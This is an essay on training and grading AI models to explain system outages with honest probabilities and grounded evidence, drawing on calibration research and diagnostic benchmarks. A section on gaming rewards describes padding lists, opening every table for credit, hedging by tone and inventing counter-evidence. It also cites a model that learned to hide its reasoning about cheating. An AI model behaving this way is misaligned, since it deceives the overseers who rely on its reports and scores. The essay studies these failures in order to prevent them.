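Some people would train the behaviour into the model. A developer can adjust the model's weights, or parameters, by rewarding it for looking at the evidence and stating honest probabilities. If this works, the model behaves this way wherever it is used, including in an ordinary chat window where somebody has pasted in a log and asked what went wrong. Others would leave the weights alone and build a system around the model. That system might include a report with required fields (such as the one for counter-evidence in Volvo's system), code that rejects unsupported claims, and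 a separate reviewer. A company can inspect such a system and change it the same day.

### Why Meta doesn't rely on a cautious prompt

The easiest option is to tell the model to be careful. Ghosh and colleagues, who built Diviner at Meta, don't think that solves the problem. Common ways of training and testing models reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and an instruction in a prompt has to overcome that. Larger models still produce plausible falsehoods. Asking a model to correct itself without giving it new evidence can make its answers worse. During an incident the model also depends on tools that can fail, for example by timing out, which ordinary code can recognise every time.

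They also keep Meta's diagnostic knowledge outside the weights, because services, owners and the meaning of measurements keep changing. When Diviner repeatedly fails in the same way, the system proposes a change to a written procedure and replays old incidents with and without it. The procedure's owner then decides whether to publish it. After more than 100 rounds, the process had produced about 30 proposals for new procedures. Existing procedures scored 20% to 40% higher after an update, but the scores come from few incidents, and the later ones may have been easier.

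Code can check that a query succeeded, but the model may still have asked the wrong question or misread the answer, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. In their controlled comparison, the same surrounding system scored 65% for groundedness with Claude and 74% with OpenAI's Codex. The two differed in more than their weights, but the surrounding system evidently doesn't fully determine how well a draft follows its evidence.

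### What a finished report teaches

Using finished investigation reports to train a model to explain failures builds hindsight bias into the training data, because the investigators already knew the cause when they wrote them. The chat service's postmortem mentions the 08:50 memory limit in its second sentence because the engineers had reproduced the failure before they wrote it. At 09:10, nobody had any reason to single out that setting. A model that learns to produce the postmortem from the 09:10 alert therefore learns to assert a cause that its evidence doesn't support.

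The remedy is to cut each case at successive dates. At each cut, the model sees only what the investigators had by then, and the final finding stays hidden until it is time to score the draft. The chat service would give four training examples:

| Cut | New evidence | What a good draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Requests have tripled, and the hit rate is missing | Put a traffic surge first, at about 56%, and ask for the number of users |
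| 09:20 | The number of users is normal | Put a cache failure at 49% and retries at 44%, and ask for the hit rate |
| 09:23 | The hit rate fell from 80% to 3% | Name the cache failure, at about 90%, and suggest a restart |
| After the tests | The failure needs both the release and the memory limit | Explain how the two changes combined |

The best-supported hypothesis at 09:10 turned out to be wrong. If a scorer marked that draft as a failure because it differed from the final finding, the model would learn to ignore good evidence. The scorer has to compare the model's probabilities with outcomes over many cases, so that a model that says 56% is not penalised for being wrong 44% of the time.

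Ghosh and colleagues already do something similar to test changes to Diviner. They replay an incident with the original alert, the saved query results and the versions of the procedures in force at the time, and they withhold the postmortem. But a replay can return only results that were saved. If at 09:10 the model runs a query for the number of messages per user, and no engineer ran that query during the incident, the replay has no result to return. A model trained this way might learn to run only the queries that people ran the first time.

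Public investigations are another possible source. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, opens a docket of factual material, such as interview transcripts, maintenance records and flight recorder data. It publishes its analysis and its finding of probable cause in a separate final report, often a year or more after the accident. A developer could therefore show the model the docket and hide the final report.

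Much of the docket tends to appear on one day, though, so somebody has to work out from the documents when investigators learned each fact. Investigators also chose what to pursue as their theory developed, so a folder full of runway charts is a hint about the cause. For famous accidents, leaving facts out of the prompt isn't enough, because the model's training data may already contain them, as with the wrong runway in the Comair flight 5191 accident. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, later events influenced models that had been told to ignore them, which suggests that an instruction to forget won't help much. Obscure accidents, and accidents more recent than the model's training data, would make better cases. Private incident records might be better still, if companies would share them.

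### What human raters reward

Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will choose, and the first model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a rater compares two drafts from 09:20. One gives a cache failure as the cause and recommends a restart. The other leaves the cause open and includes two probabilities and a request for a reading. The first is shorter, tidier and seems easier to act on, and the rater can't tell that its confidence is unjustified without checking the logs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that the reward model learns this preference, so a plausible invention can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. The claim about raters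 comes from earlier work, and the paper doesn't measure how strong the effect is on incident reports.

Preference training has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study found that the confidence these models stated in words was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. The damage from preference training presumably depends on what raters can check. Showing them the evidence available at the cut and asking them to mark each claim it supports should help. It would probably make matters worse to show them the final finding, because they would favour whichever draft had guessed it.

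### Paying for honest probabilities

A developer can avoid relying on raters' tastes by scoring the probabilities directly. At 09:20 these were 0.07 for a traffic surge (H1), 0.49 for a cache failure (H2) and 0.44 for a release causing retries (H3). We assume for now that they are right.

Accuracy, the usual score, gives one point if the leading hypothesis is true. A draft that gives H2 its honest probability of 49% and a draft that gives it 100% both lead with H2, so both have an expected score of 0.49. Accuracy therefore doesn't reward the model for reporting the 51% chance that H2 is false.

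The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The honest draft has an expected score of 1 − (0.07² + 0.49² + 0.44²), or about 0.56. The certain draft scores 0 if H2 is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected score is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

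| Forecast for H1, H2, H3 | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.07, 0.49, 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Certain of H2: 0, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Usual rates, ignoring the morning's evidence: 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.85 |

The cache really had failed that morning. The certain draft would have received no penalty and the honest one a penalty of 0.46, so training on this case alone would have rewarded overconfidence. Honest drafts score better only on average, so such training needs many cases.

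Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, propose a simpler rule for tests that allow the answer "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a mistake, so guessing never scores worse, however unsure the model is. They would instead state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

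With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) Committing to H2 at 09:20 would score 0.49 × 1 − 0.51 × 3, or about −1.04 on average, so the model should abstain. Three minutes later, with H2 at 90%, answering would score 0.60 on average.

The threshold can depend on what the reader will do with the answer. A five-minute rollback was worth trying on a chance of about one in twelve, and at that threshold a wrong answer loses only an eleventh of a point. A permanent record should have a much higher threshold. This partly reconciles the people who want a quick guess with those who want the question left open, because the same model could satisfy both if it were told which document it was writing.

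Models respond to a stated confidence threshold, but imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, without a stated threshold, Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. Stating a threshold changed when it abstained, but the model gave too little weight to its own confidence, so a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point increase in the threshold.

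*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows, for a single answer with confidence c, that training on the Brier score amounts to training on the threshold rule for every threshold at once. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The threshold rule can be rescaled, without changing any decision, so that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. The model answers whenever c is at least t, so adding up its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2. Twice that is 2cy − c², which equals y − (c − y)², or one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty.

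### What happened when researchers trained for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used that reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The point for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by blaming the outage on a squirrel and stating a confidence of 0%. With both parts, that answer scores 0, while H2 averages 0.24 at an honest confidence of 49% and −0.02 at 100%. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is always to give the answer most likely to be right, with its true probability.

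Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed, as an incident investigator does. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, then averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers across the groups.

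| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained for accuracy | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The prompt barely helped, which supports Meta's view of prompts. RLCR nearly eliminated the error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement remained (an error of 0.09) when the trained model was told to skip its analysis of uncertainty, so the training had changed more than how long it deliberated.

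A separate model that only estimated confidence did almost as well as RLCR. This supports imposing the behaviour from outside, at least for calibration, though it means training and running a second large model. The separate model was also worse than RLCR at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar kinds of question. Even with RLCR, stated confidence on those questions was off by 21 points on average, and a company's outages are surely an unfamiliar kind of question for a model trained on trivia. The model trained with RLCR could also still give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

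An incident draft needs several hypotheses, and Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to produce them in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in a single response, each with its own confidence. On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the model's three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Sampling the single-answer RLCR model three times gave 0.65, and prompting that model to list three gave 0.49. However, the new model's first diagnosis was acceptable in 43% of cases, against 55% for the single-answer model, so an engineer who reads only the first hypothesis would be worse off with the new model.

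On hard questions with one right answer, the model also tended to give three confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Training should have corrected this but didn't. The same problem matters for outages. The chat service's 7%, 49% and 44% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an unlisted cause. A fourth line for "something else" would make room for one, and the Brier score can reward a sensible number there.

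### Rewarding the evidence

A model can state honest probabilities and still name causes that it never investigated. In the conference paper *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measured this behaviour and then tried to remove it through training.

The paper covers faults in databases where one table feeds the next. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The cause is a table three steps upstream that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspects the rates and the payments that use them, then traces the connection to the dashboard. Another reads only the dashboard and a log, then guesses that the exchange rates are at fault. Both name the right table, so they would get the same mark on an ordinary test.

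Kwok and colleagues test whether a diagnosis is grounded without paying people to label cases. They start with a working database, map which objects depend on which, plant a fault, and run the system to see what breaks. Because they planted the fault, they know the cause, and the map gives the path of evidence from the cause to the symptom. A diagnosis counts as grounded if it names the right object and the agent looked at at least half of that path. They built 83 environments and 21 kinds of fault, and ranked models on 64 tasks, each run twice.

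Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of runs on average. About 18% of a typical model's right answers were ungrounded. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 69% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 20%, but similar shares of their right answers were ungrounded (15% and 16%). More capable models were right more often, but they were not clearly less prone to lucky guesses.

All 75 ungrounded right answers came from faults that produced an explicit failure. When the data was silently wrong, every right answer was grounded. In a pilot with renamed columns, where the error message included the missing column's name, GPT-5 gave the right answer every time but looked at too little of the path in 92% of runs.

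It is debatable how bad that is, because an error message is sometimes enough to identify the cause, as it was for the expired certificate. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can penalise a good short investigation. In seven of the 64 tasks, an agent that takes a shortest route from symptom to cause could fall below the halfway mark.

DataTrace also suggests that a prompt can help a capable model a lot by directing it to the evidence, although a general plea for caution may do little. In one project, the incident tracker held reports with strong clues to the faults, but GPT-5-mini never opened it. When the prompt pointed out the tracker and required the model to trace the fault upstream, GPT-5-mini read the tracker every time and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved only from 0% to 14%.

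### What the training changed

Kwok and colleagues first fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B, on sample investigations that followed the evidence. The model named the right cause more often, 34% of the time instead of 23%, but the share of its right answers that were ungrounded rose from 10% to 39%. It seems to have learned to be decisive without learning to investigate. They then trained it on pairs of investigations that reached the same right answer, to prefer the one that followed the evidence over the one that guessed. The ungrounded share didn't fall. These results are discouraging for attempts to train the behaviour from a library of example postmortems, even well-chosen ones.

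What worked was practice. The model made 12 attempts at each task, and each attempt earned:

reward = correct × (a + b × share of the path inspected) − c × (blamed a decoy)

"Correct" and "blamed a decoy" are each 1 or 0, and a, b and c are fixed weights. A decoy is an object that the researchers planted to look like the cause of the failure, although it was not. Evidence raised the score of a correct answer but not of a wrong one. Training then favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average.

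After two rounds, accuracy on about 500 held-out runs had risen from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct answers that were grounded in evidence had risen from 83.7% to 94.6%.

The reward for evidence may account for only part of the improvement. In a separate test on renamed columns, 62% of the model's right answers were ungrounded at the start. Training with a reward for correctness alone cut this to 29%, and adding the reward for evidence cut it to 21%, so about four-fifths of the improvement came without rewarding evidence. Perhaps investigating properly led to right answers more reliably, and trial and error during training reinforced it.

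Training also requires some practice attempts that show the behaviour, so that it can reinforce them. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, almost never investigated the renamed columns before answering, so its groups of attempts contained no good examples, and two rounds of training produced no measurable change.

On the wider set of 64 tasks, the gains were small. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went from 58.6% to 60.6% accuracy after similar training, and its ungrounded share stayed at 13%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Planted faults also represent real ones poorly. When Kwok and colleagues compared them with faults from real users' reports, the two sets shared no kinds of fault.

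An agent can look at evidence without using it. In a small trial with another model, each piece of evidence on the path was blanked out as the agent opened it. Of 17 runs that had been right and grounded, only two then ended in a different answer. The agents may have found the same facts elsewhere, but some were probably opening files without needing what was in them.

### How a model could game these rewards

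Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Under DataTrace's training formula, an agent that opens every table in the database gets full marks for evidence. Kwok and colleagues propose penalising cost and irrelevant searches, which would help, but the formula they used for the two rounds above doesn't include that penalty.

Padded lists are a similar problem. If a draft gets a point whenever the true cause appears anywhere on its list, long lists score best. The Brier score doesn't prevent padding by itself, because a filler hypothesis at 0% adds no loss. If the score is an average over the list, fillers improve it. The honest forecast at 09:20 has an average loss of 0.19 per hypothesis, and adding three absurd causes at 0% halves that average. Puri and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length at three, which has the same drawback as a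 template with three blank lines. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them, with a small penalty for each extra hypothesis, would let the list be as long as the evidence warrants.

Rewarding a model for sounding careful would teach it to hedge whatever the evidence. It could write "the cause remains uncertain" in every draft, or always quote the usual rates, which would be well calibrated over the year but useless for explaining any particular failure. The Brier score discourages this. In the table of forecasts, ignoring the user count raises the penalty from 0.56 to 0.85. The threshold rule also discourages it, because a model that abstains when it is 90% confident gives up 0.60 points. The reward should therefore depend on the numbers the model gives and what turned out to be true, never on its tone.

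Invented counter-evidence is harder to deal with. If every hypothesis must have an entry in the "evidence against" field, a model that has found none can make something up. Riddell and colleagues found that inventing evidence was among the most common failures even without this incentive. A developer can let the model write "none found" without penalty and have code check that every other entry matches a recorded query, much as Diviner stores observations separately from the model's prose. The model might still cite a real but irrelevant reading, which a reviewer would have to catch.

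A model trained against the reviewer may learn what gets past the reviewer. In an experiment that Ezell and colleagues cite, a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide that reasoning. A developer who uses one reviewer in training should therefore use a different one to check finished drafts.

### What has been trained so far

| Part of the behaviour | Training | How to impose it from outside |
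|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence in one answer | Worked on factual questions and mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | A separate model that estimates confidence |
| Several hypotheses with a probability each | Worked on medical cases, with a worse first choice (Puri and colleagues) | Required fields |
| Inspecting evidence before naming a cause | Worked on planted database faults, with small gains on the wider test (Kwok and colleagues) | Instructions on where to look, and code that rejects uncited claims |
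| Abstaining below a stated threshold | Proposed for tests by Kalai and colleagues, and since turned into a training reward | Code that compares the stated confidence with the threshold |
| Naming the missing reading and the next test | Only proposed | Code that sorts failed queries from empty results, and a required field |
| Judging people by what they knew at the time | Only proposed | Keeping the outcome out of the prompt |
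| All of these together, on dated incidents | Only proposed | Diviner combines several of them |

All the successful training used open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, which are far from the strongest models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have trained a model on records of real incidents, cut off at successive dates, which would be the most direct test of whether the whole behaviour can be learned.

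A company that uses a commercial model can start implementing the measures in the right-hand column now. It should keep some of them even if training improves, because the model's weights can't contain the current configuration. Training matters most for judgments that code can't make, such as which measurement would distinguish between two explanations and how much a flat user count should change the odds of each.

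## How to tell whether a model explains failures well

A company that adds a required field to its drafts, or moves to a newer model, needs a way to tell whether the explanations improved. The easiest measures to use compare a draft with an existing answer, but a bad explanation can get a perfect score on any of them.

### What the common scores reward

Text similarity measures how closely a draft resembles a reference report. ROUGE, a family of scores first used for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words also appear in the draft. Suppose the reference for the chat service is "The cache stopped supplying results at 09:00, and restarting it restored the service." The draft "The service stopped supplying results at 09:00, and restarting it restored the cache" swaps what failed with what recovered, but it still contains all 13 of the reference's words and 11 of its 12 pairs of neighbouring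 words. "Cache lookups began failing at nine, and a reboot cured them" is correct but shares only three words with the reference.

Newer measures that compare meanings handle synonyms better, but they still use the same reference report, which somebody wrote after learning the cause. A draft from 09:20 that rightly leaves the cause open will resemble that report less than a draft that makes a lucky guess.

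Top-1 accuracy measures only whether the first cause named is the right one, regardless of wording. "A traffic surge overwhelmed the cache, so add servers" would count as correct because it names the cache, although the flat user count contradicts the rest of the sentence. The lucky guess about exchange rates in the test by Kwok and colleagues would also count as correct.

A high top-1 score may also mean the test is easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules matched or beat the leading diagnostic models on four common benchmarks. On a harder set of faults, top-1 accuracy averaged 21%, and the best method reached 37%.

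Top-k accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right cause appears anywhere among the first k. With k = 3, this suits an engineer willing to check three causes, but it doesn't show which to check first. In the invented incident, a draft that lists a surge, a cache failure and retries passes a top-three test regardless of their order.

Gopal and Krishnan show that a method may need little diagnosis to get such a score. Their control simply picked the components with the largest anomalies. When they gave it a hint about which kind of measurement to use, its top three included the right component in 64.3% of cases, more than four established statistical methods achieved with the same hint. Without the hint, its score fell to 14.3%, close to chance.

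### The evidence graph in Cloud-OpsBench

*Cloud-OpsBench*, first posted in March 2026 and revised in November, also grades what the agent looked at. It contains 754 faults of 57 types, planted in two practice applications (an online shop and a train-ticket service). The researchers confirmed that each fault had taken effect, then saved the diagnostic tools' responses, about 600 per case for the shop and 1,700 for the ticket service. Every agent queries the same saved responses, so none gets an easier version of the outage.

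For each case, annotators drew up an evidence graph, which sets out the facts an investigator has to establish and the ways of establishing them. In one case the shop's currency service receives no requests. The router sends requests only to copies of the service that carry two labels, and the running copies carry just one of them. The graph has four facts, called milestones:

- **M1:** the router has no copies to send requests to.
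- **M2:** the router requires both labels.
- **M3:** the running copies lack one of them.
- **M4:** a configuration file shows both the requirement and the copies' labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent has M1 plus either M4 or both M2 and M3. The graph also records that M1 should come before the rest, while M2 and M3 can come in either order. An agent can usually establish a milestone through several queries, and any of them counts, so it doesn't have to copy an expert's commands.

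The completeness score is calculated from the milestones up. Where the graph requires several facts, the score is the average of their scores, and where it allows alternatives, the score is the highest among them. An agent that finds M1 and M2 but never checks the copies' labels gets 1 for M1 and 0.5 for the pair made up of M2 and the label check, which average to 0.75. A stricter score, evidence closure, is 1 if the evidence is complete and 0 otherwise, so this agent gets 0.

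The researchers tested eleven models, though not the strongest of late 2026. These are six of them:

| Model | Shop: right diagnosis | Shop: complete evidence | Tickets: right diagnosis | Tickets: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
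| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

A correct diagnosis had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop's cases, which is nearly half of its correct answers there. Qwen3-14B collected all the evidence but still named the wrong cause in 21.7% of the shop's cases, so a score for evidence can't replace a score for accuracy.

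The same model can also be equally accurate in two setups but give more complete evidence in one of them. GLM-5.1 diagnosed 84% of the shop's faults correctly both when it reviewed its own answer and when it ran inside OpenCode, a tool for coding agents. Its evidence was complete in 68% of cases when it reviewed its own answer and in 81% when it ran inside OpenCode.

### Right answers that scored zero

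In one ticket-service case, an agent saw connections to port 34001 fail and correctly reported that the login service was using the wrong port for its database. It never looked up the database's actual port, 3306, so an engineer would have had to find it before fixing the problem. The agent scored 0.75 for completeness and 0 for closure.

Another agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code of the shop's product catalogue. The alerts showed response times rising from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004 milliseconds, but the agent never opened the code, where a line made the program sleep for three seconds. The agent scored one third for completeness and 0 for closure. *Cloud-OpsBench* gives agents a list of the possible fault types, which makes a guess like this easier than in a real outage.

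A zero could also mean that the annotators had missed a valid route to the answer. To check, the researchers read 100 investigations in which the agent reached the right answer with incomplete evidence. The agent had proved the cause in a way that the graph left out in only 5% of them. In 73%, it had stopped at a telling error message without tracing the error to its source, and in 22% it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault.

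The 73% figure is debatable. An engineer who reads that a certificate has expired can reasonably stop there, and the researchers accept that such messages often indicate the right fault. They reply that a repair requires identifying the faulty item itself, and the port case supports them. But for a draft meant only to help get the service back by 09:25, a strict closure score is too demanding a standard.

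### Labels for each step

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the route from the cause to the symptom, whereas most collections of faults record only where the fault was. The researchers planted the faults themselves, so they could start from a known cause and follow its effects forwards. Someone who works backwards from a slow website, by contrast, can connect it to almost anything. For the chat service, the labels would run from the two changes to the full cache, then to the extra back-end requests, and then to the slow service.

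Eleven models attempted the collection's 500 cases. On average, they named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified route in only 61.5%. If both figures are shares of all the cases, about 19% of the correct answers lacked a verified route. The models found the exact set of causes in just 20.7% of cases, so naming at least one correct service is a generous test.

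Several of the same researchers studied 5,000 investigations in more detail in *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). They asked each agent to finish by mapping how the fault had spread, then compared its links with those in a map that people had checked. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and falls for missing or invented links. With one agent design, replacing a Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised top-1 accuracy at finding the faulty service from 79.2% to 90.0%. But among the cases each model got right, the link score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the better model explained the spread of the fault hardly any better.

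The agents didn't have to back each link with a query, so this score measures only the explanation they wrote, which is also what a reader of a postmortem sees. *Cloud-OpsBench* grades the search that led to the explanation. A good test needs to grade both the explanation and the search.

Some evidence suggests that grading the process measures something useful. Lu and colleagues catalogued the mistakes in failed investigations and built a prototype to guard against them. On two other collections of faults, those mistakes became rarer and top-1 accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every setup they tested.

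A public competition has adopted a simpler version. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) describes the competition's 400 cases, in which agents earn marks for identifying the faulty component and the key evidence from each kind of telemetry. This scoring is meant to separate grounded reasoning from "keyword luck".

### Software fixes that passed by luck

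Programmers have a more objective test than incident investigators because they can run the repaired code. Even so, *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful fixes as lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest success rate of the eight models, but 18.7% of its successes were lucky.

To get these figures, the researchers merged at least five successful attempts at each task into a map of known good routes. They scored the remaining attempts on how well they followed the map and on whether they moved sensibly from exploring to editing to testing. An attempt that passed its tests but scored below a set cutoff counted as lucky.

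The 122 "lucky" fixes include 42 that came from repeated trial and error, 41 partial repairs that passed because the tests had gaps, and 15 valid solutions that took an unusual route. Leaving out those 15 would lower the overall rate of lucky fixes to 9.4%.

Those 15 matter more for incidents than you would expect from their number. Claude diagnosed the New Year's Eve errors well because it left the usual route from an exception to a bug report and traced them to fraudulent accounts. A score based on typical investigations might have penalized this. The evidence graph is less likely to do so, because it lists the facts an investigator needs, and any query that produces them counts.

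### Who decides what the right answer is

Researchers who plant a fault know what they changed, but they don't always know what to call the root cause. The chat service's outage needed both the 08:40 release and the 08:50 memory limit. If the answer key listed only the release, a draft that named the limit would fail. The key should list both, with partial credit for naming one.

For real incidents, somebody has to write the answer key, and people disagree. One of the two engineers at Volvo accepted explanations for nine of 12 incidents, while the other accepted explanations for only four of the same 12. More precise instructions reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. *CUADebug* (2026) collects failures of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its annotators were briefed on how to tell the earliest mistake from its consequences, but they still chose different steps as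 the root cause in about one case in seven before settling their differences.

Such disagreements can change which system ranks first. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has 294 records of failed agents, each labelled by more than one person. The researchers repeatedly picked one person's label for each record at random and re-ranked six diagnostic methods. The full ranking varied with the choice of labels, though first place varied less.

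Reviewers who accept almost everything can also agree often by chance. In the study by Lu and colleagues, one annotator prepared each map of a fault with help from software, and two reviewers accepted or rejected it. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the 500 maps. But each accepted about 97% of the maps, and two people accepting maps at random at those rates would have agreed 93.6% of the time. Corrected for chance, the reviewers' agreement was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reviewers who start from a finished answer may also anchor on it, so it is better for at least some of them to write their own first.

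An official finding can be wrong. In 1995 senior Royal Air Force officers found that two pilots who died in a helicopter crash on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland had been grossly negligent. The British government set that finding aside in 2011, after an independent review. For those 16 years, a model tested against the official record would have been marked correct for blaming the pilots.

Graders should judge a draft's reasoning before they see the official finding. Gopal and Krishnan warn that a model that already knows the answer can build a chain of evidence that the evidence alone wouldn't single out. In a model grader, this is hindsight bias, and human graders surely have it too.

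Language models do much of the grading in these tests because they are cheap. They tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers that resemble their own, and when they compare two drafts, the order can affect the result. These biases can affect grades most when the model judges broad qualities, such as the causal soundness and incident specificity that *GALA* (2025) included in its evaluation of written diagnoses. They have much less room to affect the answer to a narrower question, such as whether the seventh query returned the number in the draft's third sentence. Developers can also check the judge by giving it drafts with known errors and counting how many it catches.

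### Matched cases

Graders can assess a model's draft without agreeing on what caused the failure. The tester gives the model two versions of an incident that differ in one fact. The graders then need to agree only on how the explanation should change, which is often easier than agreeing on why the service failed.

The vendor Causely used such a pair in its own benchmark study, *Causely* (2026). One version of the application had a defect that made a payment service reject every transaction. The other version didn't have the defect, and the right answer was that there was no root cause.

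The table below extends this to the whole behaviour. It combines published methods and is not an existing benchmark. *Cloud-OpsBench* lists missing and contradictory evidence among its future extensions.

| What is tested | Version A | Version B | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence | The cache's hit rate is missing | The hit rate fell from 80% to 3% | Share of pairs in which the draft leaves the cause open in A and names it in B |
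| The user's theory | "The release is causing retries" | "The cache has failed" | Difference in the probability of retries, ideally near zero |
| A search for repeated requests | The search timed out | The search covered every server and found none | Fall in the probability of retries from A to B, ideally from 44% to about 4% |
| The outcome of one decision | An outage follows the 08:40 release | A quiet morning follows it | Difference in the draft's verdict on the decision, from −3 to 3, ideally zero |
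| A request for a culprit | "Who is to blame?" | No such question | Number of judgements about people that no record supports, ideally zero in both |
| A plain case | Every connection reports an expired certificate | None | Probability given to the certificate, ideally about 99%, and number of other causes listed, ideally zero |

For the decisive evidence, a pair should count only if the model gets both versions right. A model that always names a cause would be right in every version B, and one that always hedges would be right in every version A. Each would score 50% if the versions were scored separately, but zero on pairs. A draft that leaves the cause open should pass only if it asks for the hit rate, because it still has to suggest the next test, as Ghosh and colleagues expect of Diviner.

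The user in the second pair must have no information that the model lacks, because otherwise their suspicion would be evidence. The grader should also follow *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) in rejecting any answer whose reasoning disputes the user's belief but whose conclusion adopts it, even when the conclusion is right.

The pair with the failed search tests for a common mistake, treating silence or missing data as a sign of health. Lu and colleagues classified the failed investigations of one agent design and found this mistake in 30.0% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.2% of those with Qwen. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, a query that the recording doesn't cover can return an empty result, which means only that nobody saved the answer. A test built from recordings should return an explicit "not recorded" for such queries.

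The prompt for the decision pair must contain everything the developers knew at 08:40, so that the outage adds no evidence about how well they decided. In the culprit pair, a model should also fail if it refuses to say which team made which change.

### Scoring a draft

Suppose the model receives version A of the first five rows together. It is 09:20, the number of users is normal, the hit rate is missing and the search for repeated requests has timed out. The user suspects that the release is causing retries and asks who is to blame. The model writes:

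> The 08:40 release is probably making the software resend requests (70%). A cache failure is less likely (25%), because the hit rate looks normal. The number of users is normal, so a traffic surge is unlikely (5%). The developers were careless to release so close to the morning rush. The next step is to undo the release.

The tester then changes one fact at a time and asks again. For the last row, the tester gives the model the certificate case. The results below, like the draft, are invented.

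| What is tested | This draft | After the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence | Calls a missing hit rate normal | Names the cache failure, at 90% | Fails the pair |
| The user's theory | Retries at 70% | Retries at 35%, cache failure at 60% | Moves 35 points on a hunch |
| Failed or empty search | Retries at 70% | Retries at 62% | Falls 8 points |
| Outcome of the decision | Careless (−2) | Sensible (1) | Differs by 3 |
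| Request for a culprit | One unsupported judgement | None | One too many |
| Plain case | Does not apply | Certificate at 98%, no other causes | Passes |

This draft would pass a top-three test, because the cache failure is on its list, but it would fail a top-1 test. The same model put the cache first when the user suspected it, and would then have passed the top-1 test, so its accuracy depends partly on what the user already suspects.

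The third row shows that the model barely distinguishes a search that failed from one that found nothing. If a completed search that finds nothing cuts a 44% probability to about 4%, it should cut even a 70% probability to about 11%. In these runs, the model used the word "careless" only when there was an outage that morning and someone asked who was to blame.

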